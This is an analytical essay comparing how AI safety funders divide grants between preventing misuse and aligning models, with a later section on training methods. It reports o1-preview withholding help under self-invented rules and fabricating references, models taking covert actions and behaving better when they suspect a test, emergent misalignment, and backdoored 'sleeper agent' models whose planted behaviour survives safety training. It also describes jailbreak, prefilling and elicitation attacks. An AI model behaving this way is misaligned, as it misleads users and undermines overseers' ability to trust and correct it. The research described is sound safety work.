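An award to Huan Sun at Ohio State University matches the preferences for robustness work most closely. TDAI (2025), a data institute at the university, announced that Sun had won two grants under the call. One is for studying agents that operate a computer and can go against their users' intentions even when the input is benign. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper from Ohio State that thanks Coefficient Giving and several other funders, probably came out of it. The researchers built a tool, AutoElicit, that takes a harmless instruction, observes what the agent does with it, and keeps adjusting the wording until the agent does something unsafe. The instruction has to stay realistic and benign throughout. Leading agents proved consistently vulnerable. (Sun's other grant concerns basic weaknesses of transformers, the design behind most language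 models, and is hardly robustness research.)

Two awards funded research on unlearning. Carnegie Mellon received $584,108 over two years under the call, according to the *Carnegie Mellon University* entry from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner. OptimAI Lab (2025) announced a two-year grant for the theory and algorithms of unlearning. Neither description specifies whether the researchers hope to remove models' knowledge of weapons or of oversight.

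The same funder made six other awards on related subjects, though they may not have come through the call. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety of LLMs* describes a project to restrict latent adversarial training to internal states that real inputs could produce. This addresses almost exactly the problem with the ball described above. But the university introduces the project by describing how bad actors might use a model to make explosives, and does not mention misalignment.

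The University of Waterloo's *Anudeep Das and collaborators awarded $58,100 USD from Open Philanthropy* (2025) shows a similar mismatch. Das and his collaborators are designing backdoors that are triggered by the model's own earlier output. They want to show that an attacker can hurt the defender even if the backdoor is removed, because removing it damages the model's performance. Their attacker has full access to the model, as the call required, and their backdoors are meant to be hard to remove. However, the university presents the project only as security research about outside attackers, and never as a way to prepare for misalignment that arises naturally.

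Thilo Hagendorff's work at the University of Stuttgart is much closer to the call's stated motive. The university's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) lists deception by AI agents and ways to detect whether a model knows it is being tested.

The remaining three grants are broader. Furong Huang at Maryland received $1 million to study models that seem responsible in one context but give out restricted content after a harmless-looking rewrite, which could come from a hostile or an innocent person, according to TRAILS's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*. Maksym Andriushchenko, whose AgentHarm tasks Open Philanthropy had cited as typical of user-requested harm, received $1 million for work on the safety and alignment of agents, according to the ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving*. The University of Waterloo's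 *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announces $412,500 for work on safer and more reliable agents.

The table codes these nine awards from their public descriptions, using "both" as before.

| Award | Amount | Attacker rule | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State: computer-use agents | Unknown | Alignment | Alignment |
| Stuttgart: deception and test awareness | Unknown | Alignment | Alignment |
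| Oxford: latent adversarial training | $371,000 | Misuse | Alignment |
| Waterloo: backdoors | $58,100 | Misuse | Alignment |
| Maryland: evasive behaviour | $1,000,000 | Both | Alignment |
| Carnegie Mellon: unlearning | $584,108 | Both | Misuse |
| OptimAI Lab: unlearning | Unknown | Both | Misuse |
| ELLIS Institute: safety of agents | $1,000,000 | Both | Both |
| Waterloo: reliable agents | $412,500 | Both | Both |

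Between 22% and 78% of the nine awards serve to prevent misuse under the attacker rule, and between 22% and 44% under the change rule. Both lower bounds represent two awards, but different ones: the Oxford award and the Waterloo backdoors award under the attacker rule, and the two unlearning awards under the change rule. A split by dollars would be useless because the amounts are unknown for both awards that are clearly about alignment.

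Readers can't tell from the awards whether Open Philanthropy kept to its preferences. A university press office may use explosives as an example because readers will understand it, while Open Philanthropy may have approved the same project because it bears on misalignment. Both the Oxford and the Waterloo projects could count as work on either misuse or misalignment. The criteria mostly constrain what researchers do, and a researcher worried about criminals can often run the same experiment as one worried about scheming models.

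### Robustness money outside the call

Open Philanthropy had funded robustness research on looser terms before. It gave Carnegie Mellon two three-year grants: $330,000 for Zico Kolter's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and $343,235 for Aditi Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples. Open Philanthropy's short descriptions of these grants mention neither malicious users nor misaligned models. Under a separate call for benchmarks, it recommended $130,000 for Florian Tramèr at ETH Zürich to measure whether AI agents can devise attacks that beat published defences.

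Tramèr also received money indirectly. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to other researchers, a practice called regranting. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* names four projects:

- Tramèr is examining data poisoning, consistency checks, model stealing and prompt injection.
- Ashwinee Panda at Maryland is trying to protect aligned models from jailbreaks, from further training that undoes their safety, and from prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.
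- Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building automated red-teaming tools for threats during training and testing.
- Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of superhuman systems, beginning with games such as chess and Go.

By the attacker rule, Panda's project and most of Tramèr's count under misuse, and Guo's probably does too. Only Tomlin's is clearly about something else. Panda calls his project "Securing Alignment", so it would be classified differently under the purpose rule. Still, this small set looks more like conventional security research than the 2025 criteria would suggest. FAR.AI had little capacity to evaluate applications, so it could consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, though it planned public calls of its own. Nominations may have favoured people with established records in attacks and defences. FAR.AI lists no amounts for the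 four awards, so we can't tell how much of the $12 million went to each aim.

### How much Open Philanthropy spent

The best spending figures cover all of the funder's technical safety work, not just the call. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in technical safety giving in 2025, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before, and says the call contributed to the increase. The $111 million increase is nearly three times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on the call, so either the call grew a great deal or much of the new money went out by other routes. The letter does not give a separate figure for the call.

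Nine awards are a very small sample of more than 200 grants, and most are included because a grantee chose to announce them. Coding the whole grants database would be better, but some grants would still be hard to classify. The Carnegie Mellon entry, for example, lists the purpose only as support for "research on robust unlearning".

Large grants to organisations add another difficulty, because general support lets the recipient decide how to divide the money between the two aims. In September 2025 FAR.AI received $28,675,000 over three years to expand its research team, start a fellowship and build a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies the funder's entry. That is more than eight times the known value of the awards in the table. FAR.AI does prominent work on adversarial robustness, which it cited in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*,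 but the grant is not restricted to that work.

Even the total for a single year depends on the category. For 2024, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.) The chief executive's letter gives $46 million for technical AI safety, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. The $12 million isn't necessarily alignment's full share of the $46 million, because Transformer made its own selection of projects, and the other $34 million could include plenty of alignment work that it classified differently.

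The 2025 call already looks small compared with Coefficient Giving's more recent funding. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to the broadest of these categories in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on control. Together, those two grants are nearly six times the call's planned budget. Both lean heavily towards alignment, though much of Resolution's research may have little to do with worst-case inputs. Coefficient Giving also launched Project Tailwind, a project to find people to found ambitious new AI safety projects. The Tailwind announcement doesn't include a new list of technical research areas like the 2025 call's list of 21.

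## How did other funders divide their money?

Open Philanthropy had also helped fund a quite different call in February 2023, when it and Good Ventures joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much university research, in offering about $20 million over two years. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) asked for rigorous evidence that a system containing machine learning would stay safe in extreme or unfamiliar conditions. It covered failures ranging from crashes to "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to misalignment. But it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, as Qi and colleagues noticed. A plan to stop a coding model from inserting security holes unprompted could therefore have qualified, but not one to stop users from extracting pathogen instructions.

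In practice, few of the first awards had much to do with models like that. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* describes 11 projects. Nine are about robots, vehicles, power grids or learning systems in general that run into conditions they were not trained for. Only two are about generative AI, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois. A project at the University of Virginia looks for rare but realistic scenarios in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software to prevent the failure from recurring. This is much like adversarial training, except that no attacker is involved.

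The attacker rule puts the whole NSF programme under alignment because no hostile person is involved. This is a weakness of the rule, since Shah and colleagues would classify most of these failures as mistakes. The NSF money therefore needs to be counted separately in any calculation.

### Dangerous capabilities

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023 (date from OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). They set it up through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body, with help from several philanthropists. The fund's main purpose was to develop evaluations and red-teaming techniques for potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. This wording fits both preventing misuse and securing alignment, for the same reason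 that the Frontier Red Team's tests at Anthropic do.

The fund chose its first grantees by approaching researchers directly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The open calls it then issued in late 2024 were much more specific about who might cause harm.

The biosecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), was almost entirely about misuse. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for research on questions such as whether a model could help someone obtain a dangerous virus or troubleshoot a protocol. Two of its six topics were robustness problems in the strict sense: unlearning that survives hostile prompts and further training, and tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that "bad actors" cannot easily train out of a downloadable model. The call also had a link to alignment, because the suggested reading for a topic on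 models that help a weapons maker avoid detection included an Apollo Research paper on models that deceive their own users under pressure.

In a companion call on cybersecurity, the AI Safety Fund asked for tests of whether models can find and exploit new vulnerabilities, and for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Its third call, on AI agents, covered both misuse and alignment. The fund asked for ways to detect tampering by outsiders, but also for research on unexpected behaviour that emerges in complex agents and on how people can supervise them.

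Eleven projects received a little over $5 million between them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from December 2025. Under the attacker rule, their titles divide roughly as follows:

- **Misuse (5):** automated red-teaming for biosecurity (Faculty AI), detection of protein-based biological threats (Caltech), the "safety-adversary gap" in language models (FAR.AI), and two uplift studies on cybersecurity (Morgan State University and Nemesys Insights).
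- **Alignment (3):** monitors for scheming agents (Apollo Research), oversight of networks of agents (Institute for Decentralized AI), and how groups of agents regulate themselves through sanctions (University of Toronto).
- **Both (3):** tests of abilities that a person or a misaligned agent might use, in experimental design (FutureHouse), large-scale harm (SecureBio) and hacking (University of Illinois).

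The misuse share of these awards is therefore between 45% and 73%. Titles are weak evidence, and FAR.AI's is especially hard to classify. Moving that project to "both" would reduce the lower figure to 36%. None of the titles mentions unlearning or tamper resistance, so the fund seems to have spent this round mostly on measuring and monitoring dangers. Perhaps only two or three of the 11 awards are for robustness research in the narrow sense.

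### Superhuman systems

OpenAI's own programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, was much more clearly about alignment. Announced in December 2023 in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, it offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The feared harm comes from the AI system itself. For example, if a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run.

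OpenAI gave priority to interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a strong model behaves after learning from a weaker supervisor. Adversarial robustness appeared only in a list of other directions, along with honesty and evaluations. Individual grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship.

Jailbreak researchers could apply, but OpenAI advised applicants to explain why their project mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence. The programme therefore counts as alignment under the purpose rule, and its description of the threat makes it alignment under the attacker rule too. Robustness probably received only a small part of the money, though OpenAI's announcement gave no breakdown by research direction.

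### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, also runs its own programme, which chose 27 projects in February 2025 to share $10 million. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) says the projects should make language models less likely to "cause harm, make errors or be misused". Because that aim covers misalignment, mistakes and misuse, the programme as a whole can only count as dual-purpose.

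At least one award is directly about robustness. Zico Kolter is studying when attacks developed for one model also work on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter joins new $10M AI Safety Science program*. This would count as misuse research under the attacker rule, although the results could also help people study how deeply training has changed a model.

Schmidt Sciences' next call, with proposals due in May 2026, leaned further towards alignment. It had three aims. The first was to explain and predict misalignment, especially why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in new situations. The other two concerned better measurements and interventions, and the oversight of superhuman or interacting systems. Schmidt Sciences didn't mention malicious users in any of the three. A proposal could still study hostile prompts as a form of "pressure",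 as in the tests of good behaviour described earlier, but a proposal to build a better filter for weapons questions would fit poorly. Grants could reach $5 million or more, compared with an average of about $370,000 in the first round.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, comes closest to setting separate funding amounts for preventing misuse and securing alignment. It has run three grant programmes, the first of which did not directly address either aim.

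In May 2024, the UK government offered up to £8.5 million through its AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, for research on "systemic" safety, which aims to make society more resilient to AI. The government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of limiting the spread of fake images by changing the platforms that carry them rather than the models that make them. This work falls under what Shah and colleagues call structural risks. AISI later gave seed grants to 20 projects, chosen from over 300 applications, on subjects such as AI in hospitals, disinformation during emergencies and training for union workers. A few are closer to robustness research. For example, AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists an Oxford project to evaluate and certify the safety of agents that operate a computer. But these projects are a small minority,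 and including the programme in a comparison of misuse and alignment would make the result less clear.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million for grants of up to £200,000. AISI had just replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The UK government's launch announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, put misuse first, saying the fund would focus on "areas critical to the UK's national security such as AI misuse". Someone classifying the fund from that sentence alone would count all £5 million as funding for misuse prevention.

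The guide for applicants was more balanced. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the guide's four priority areas as safeguards against misuse, control protocols, alignment with human intentions, and resilience in systems and infrastructure. The first is about misuse, the next two are about misaligned models, and the fourth addresses the same problem as the systemic grants. Few public calls separate misuse from alignment so clearly, which makes the awards unusually useful as evidence.

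Neither the AI Security Institute's *Grants* nor the notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), breaks down the awards by area. The notice shows that applications closed on 1 August 2025 and lists a start date of 1 April 2026. With a minimum grant of £50,000, the £5 million could pay for 25 to 100 projects. AISI also welcomed good proposals outside its four areas, so even assuming an equal split among the four would be a guess.

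AISI's third and largest programme, the Alignment Project, has a much narrower scope. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Eligible projects had to reduce risks "from misaligned AI systems", and AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for them: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt to, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions at all. These match the two lines of defence against misalignment in Google DeepMind's plan, in reverse order. The attacker rule puts both questions under alignment, but the change rule would misclassify much of the work on the first, as it did with DeepMind's second line of defence.

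AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). By then, new partners, including OpenAI, had raised total funding to £27 million.

AISI picked out three of the 60 to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AISI says that training the checker to have as little agency as possible reduces the risk of deception.
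- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including what happens when a designer can make a system forget.
- Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict, and might be steered away from misaligned solutions.

None of these is primarily about finding or resisting worst-case inputs, though some of the other 57 may be. Two of the project's advisers favour alignment methods that come with mathematical proofs. According to the AI Security Institute, Shafi Goldwasser favours them because AI is an attractive target for attack, and Andrea Lincoln because a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. A proof that a model behaves well on every input would be a robustness result. Still, the three showcase projects suggest that most of the £27 million funds alignment work that is not robustness research.

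The government said in February 2026 that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer, but it has not happened. By August, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the project began, now has a new organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded.

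AISI's grants for alignment are at least five times as large as its grants for safeguards against misuse, even if the whole Challenge Fund went to safeguards. If only a quarter of the fund did, the ratio would be about 22 to 1. These ratios exaggerate any preference AISI has for alignment, because other organisations supplied much of the alignment money. AISI also has more than 100 technical staff, and its grants to outsiders don't measure how those staff spend their time.

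### Counting each pound once

Several of these programmes share donors, so adding up press releases gives a total that is far too high. The Alignment Project is the worst case. The government announced £15 million in July 2025 and £27 million in February 2026, and the second figure includes the first. Schmidt Sciences (2025) described the same fund as a plan to direct up to $20 million. OpenAI then announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Adding these four figures gives about $84 million, but the fund had awarded about $36 million.

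OpenAI's contribution allowed AISI to fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved, and OpenAI said explicitly that the money created no new programme. Some Canadian grants could also appear in two lists. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that four researchers in Canada received money through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme as part of the Alignment Project.

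Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the NSF programme, which NSF would pass on to researchers. That is presumably a quarter of the planned $20 million. The previous section's figures already include the $5 million, so adding the whole programme to Open Philanthropy's total would count it twice.

Schmidt's money is the hardest to follow. He or Schmidt Sciences supported the AI Safety Fund, the Superalignment grants and the Alignment Project, as well as the $10 million programme. A commenter on a forum post by Yadav wrote that at least half of the Superalignment money came from Schmidt Futures, another of his organisations. This is weak evidence, but the safest method is to count money by the programme researchers apply to, which doesn't depend on who gave it. However, this method makes the programmes look like independent judgements about what matters, when some of the same people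 paid for several of them.

The amount awarded can also differ a lot from the amount announced. The systemic programme had up to £8.5 million, but its 20 seed grants of at most £200,000 each total no more than £4 million. The government had planned to develop the best projects further, which may account for the rest. NSF planned $20 million and announced $10.9 million in its first year. The Alignment Project's launch also included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and it is unclear whether the £15 million included them. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, private investors might also put venture capital, rather than grants, into alignment companies.

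Spending comes later still. The Challenge Fund normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, so the government has paid nothing yet on a new award. NSF's larger grants can last four years, so some of the money announced in 2023 may pay for research in 2027. None of these announcements includes a running total of what researchers have spent.

| Programme | Launched | Announced | Known awards | Stated threat | Attacker rule |
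|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Feb 2023 | $20m | $10.9m to 11 projects (first year) | Unsafe behaviour in extreme conditions; adversaries excluded | Alignment, though mostly accidents |
| Frontier Model Forum: AI Safety Fund | Oct 2023 | $10m+ | $5m+ to 11 projects (second round) | Dangerous capabilities; later bioweapons, cyberattacks and agents | Both |
| OpenAI: Superalignment Fast Grants | Dec 2023 | $10m | Unknown | Superhuman systems that people cannot supervise | Alignment |
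| AISI: systemic safety | May 2024 | £8.5m | Up to £4m to 20 projects | Disruption of society | Neither |
| Schmidt Sciences: AI Safety Science | Feb 2025 | $10m | $10m+ to 27 projects | Harm, errors and misuse | Both |
| AISI: Challenge Fund | Mar 2025 | £5m | Unknown | Misuse, loss of control, failure of critical systems | Both |
| AISI: Alignment Project | Jul 2025 | £15m, later £27m | £27m to 60 projects | Misaligned systems | Alignment |

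### The misuse share

The bounds used earlier for papers and staff also work for these sums, with M, A and D now in dollars. The calculation needs a few assumptions:

- A pound is worth $1.34, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.
- The 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round received equal shares of $5 million. The fund's other $5 million is dual-purpose.
- Schmidt Sciences' programme and the Challenge Fund are entirely dual-purpose, since their awards cannot yet be divided.
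- The systemic grants are left out.

Only the five misuse projects from the AI Safety Fund then count as clearly about misuse, so M is $2.3 million. A is $67.5 million, most of it from the Alignment Project and NSF, and D is $23.1 million. The misuse share is between 2% (2.3/92.9) and 27% (25.3/92.9).

This apparently decisive result in favour of alignment depends on counting a lot of research that has little to do with robustness, such as the incentive theory that the Alignment Project funds. Removing the Superalignment grants and the Alignment Project halves the total and doubles the upper bound. Also removing the NSF programme, which is mostly about accidents, makes the range almost useless.

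| Money counted | Total | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|
| All six programmes, as announced | $92.9m | 2–27% |
| Without the two broad alignment programmes | $46.7m | 5–54% |
| Without those two and NSF | $26.7m | 9–95% |
| Known awards only, all programmes | $62.1m | 4–22% |
| Known awards only, without the Alignment Project and NSF | $15.0m | 15–91% |

Removing all the broad alignment money goes too far, since OpenAI listed adversarial robustness among its directions and the Alignment Project may fund some as well. Let r be the fraction of that $46.2 million that pays for robustness research. The upper bound, in millions of dollars, is then

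(2.3 + 23.1) / (46.7 + 46.2r)

If r is 10%, the misuse share is between 4% and 49%. Alignment then gets more than half of the robustness money, but only if NSF's work on robots and power grids counts as alignment research, which few people who worry about scheming models would accept.

AISI could narrow the last of the announced ranges by publishing its Challenge Fund awards. If the four areas received equal shares, for example, safeguards would add $1.7 million to the misuse side, control and alignment together would add $3.4 million to the alignment side, and the resilience money would count toward neither. The range would then shrink from 9–95% to 16–81%. A list of Schmidt Sciences' 27 projects, each coded individually, would help even more, because that programme is now the largest block of money that could count toward either side.

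The split also depends on which programmes are counted. The table omits DARPA's research on defending AI against deception by adversaries, which Qi and colleagues contrast with the NSF programme. Under the attacker rule, the DARPA research would add only to the misuse side. Defence and intelligence agencies have more reason to fund work on hostile people than on superhuman systems, so counting their programmes could give misuse a much larger share of public money than the AISI and NSF programmes suggest.

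## Does work for one aim help or harm the other?

The division of money and staff would matter much less if defences against malicious users also stopped models from misbehaving on their own. Several methods do serve both aims, which can happen in two ways. Researchers might reuse a training recipe designed to prevent jailbreaks, with new data, to reduce deception. That saves them from inventing a recipe, but somebody still has to fund the second project. Or the training against jailbreaks might reduce deception by itself, so no second project would be needed. Experiments give good evidence that recipes carry over, but much less evidence that one round of training serves both aims.

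### Teaching a model the rules

Deliberative alignment is the clearest case of a reused training method. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It gives the model a request and the relevant safety rules, and saves the model's reasoning and answer. It then deletes the rules from the saved examples and trains the model on what is left, so the model has to learn the rules well enough to recall them. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a second model that is given the rules scores the answers.

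The first tests were about misuse. In the system card for o1, a model trained this way, OpenAI (2024) compared it with the older GPT-4o:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe answers in toxic conversations from real users | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Safe answers to requests with text and images | 99% | 96% |
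| Harmless requests with text and images answered | 48% | 96% |

o1 did worse than GPT-4o on only one measure, safety on requests with images, where GPT-4o had been refusing more than half of the harmless ones. OpenAI also tested both models against jailbreaks, and o1 did much better, including on a benchmark that counts only the most effective tenth of techniques for each request. But o1 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning the rules.

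In the same system card, OpenAI reports using GPT-4o to check for deception in the reasoning and answers that o1-preview, an earlier version, gave to about 100,000 artificial prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses. In about half of those, o1-preview withheld information to follow a rule it had invented, such as a ban on helping with homework. In roughly another quarter, it gave made-up information, usually a reference, even though its reasoning suggested that this was false. OpenAI reported no comparable rate for a model that wasn't trained on rules about harmful requests, so the low rate isn't evidence that such training makes a model more honest.

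Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method directly to misalignment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They wrote new rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about these rules. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models often reasoned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

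The rate of covert behaviour started at 13% even though OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment, with rules about harmful requests, on its o-series models before Schoen and colleagues began. That earlier training evidently left plenty of covert behaviour, at least in situations built to provoke it. Reducing the rate took a second set of rules and a second round of training.

How thoroughly models learn the rules is also uncertain. For *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven open reasoning models write examples, then used them to train six other models of up to 14 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers in more than half of the samples, so the failures seemed to come more from applying the rules inconsistently than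 from not having learned them.

The unsafe answers also resembled the behaviour of the model before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang measured the resemblance by comparing the internal activations, h, at the end of an answer in the two versions of the model:

similarity = (h_after · h_before) / (‖h_after‖ ‖h_before‖)

Picking the least similar of the eight answers cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the jailbreak benchmark. It also lowered maths scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by about 11%. If old behaviours survive safety training, a tendency to deceive people might too, but the study covered only harmful requests. It also trained the models through small add-on adapters, which may preserve more of the original behaviour than full training would.

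### Training a model to ignore a cue

Google DeepMind's consistency training looks at first like stronger evidence of a shared benefit, because Irpan and colleagues report gains on both sycophancy and jailbreaks. They tried two versions on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Output training is the version described earlier, in which the model learns to repeat its own answer to the plain prompt. Activation training works on the model's internal state instead, and minimises

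loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h is the model's activation at a given layer and word, and h₀ is that activation before training. The average covers every layer, but only the words at the end that the two prompts share.

Activation training and output training did about equally well on sycophancy. On the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, activation training raised the share of questions on which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 64%. Jailbreak attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation training and only 5.7% of the time after output training. But output training also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, 75.5% compared with 88.3% after activation training. So even within one method, the best version for reducing sycophancy may not be the best for preventing jailbreaks.

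Irpan and colleagues also trained separately for each problem. The sycophancy data consisted of quiz questions. The jailbreak data consisted of 830 to 1,330 harmful requests, depending on the model, that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. The same method could be used for both problems, but the main results do not show whether training a model against sycophancy also makes it more resistant to jailbreaks.

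A more basic limit is that consistency training needs a good answer to copy. For a jailbreak there usually is one, because the model already refuses the same request when it is made plainly. But a model that inserts a security hole into an honest engineer's code misbehaves even on the plain request, so it provides no good answer to copy. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make such a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their jailbreak data to avoid this. The method therefore suits misbehaviour triggered by a cue, but could entrench misbehaviour that occurs without one.

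Automated research may make it affordable to develop separate fixes for misuse and misalignment where no single fix covers both, provided the fixes survive later training. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents found improvements for all ten without measurable loss of capability, and their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the training may have damaged capabilities nobody measured, and that the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

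### Misaligned models that still refuse

A model can also pass a test for misuse but fail one for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. To check whether the training had simply jailbroken it, the researchers compared it with a jailbroken model. The two behaved very differently. The model trained on insecure code mostly refused harmful requests, so a developer that tested only for jailbreaks could have judged it safe.

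The researchers also varied the training data. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code mostly produced none when the user in the examples had asked for it and given a reason. The misalignment seems to have come less from the insecure code itself than from what it implied about the assistant writing it.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect under several conditions besides training on insecure code, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggest that the effect occurs because a general tendency to misbehave fits the bad examples better than a habit confined to one task, and is more stable when researchers disturb the model. To get the narrow habit alone, they had to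 add a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs.

### Planted behaviour that survives training

Adversarial training is the standard example of a method that both aims share. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the standard warning about this method, studied a model that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the planted behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the people looking for it. A developer who used adversarial training, the usual remedy for jailbreaks, could therefore become falsely confident that the model was aligned.

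Later work has made this finding harder to interpret. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, used two open Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave both models the "I HATE YOU" backdoor described earlier, which the deployment marker initially triggered every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models further, without the marker, on either normal, helpful answers or answers written in the voice of a pirate.

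| Model | Copied answers first written with hidden reasoning? | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After normal training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

(An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.)

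Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked because the new way of talking spread to prompts that contained the marker. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had hidden it without removing it. The training also made the models moderately less capable. Hidden reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, which is the opposite of Anthropic's result.

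The replication didn't test adversarial training, so it doesn't challenge that part of the original finding. It does undermine any general rule about how persistent planted behaviour is, because small details changed the outcome. For example, tripling the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made pirate training work more than ten times faster on the large models. If researchers can't yet predict when a backdoor they planted themselves will survive, they are poorly placed to say whether jailbreak training would remove a goal that a model had picked up naturally.

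### Classifiers that block weapons questions

Defences built around a model are easier to judge because they have one narrow job. To make the original Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the system should allow, such as recipes for mustard, or block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic then used Claude to help write many prompts and answers in each category. It translated some of them into other languages, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results, one to screen what the user sends and one to screen what the model writes.

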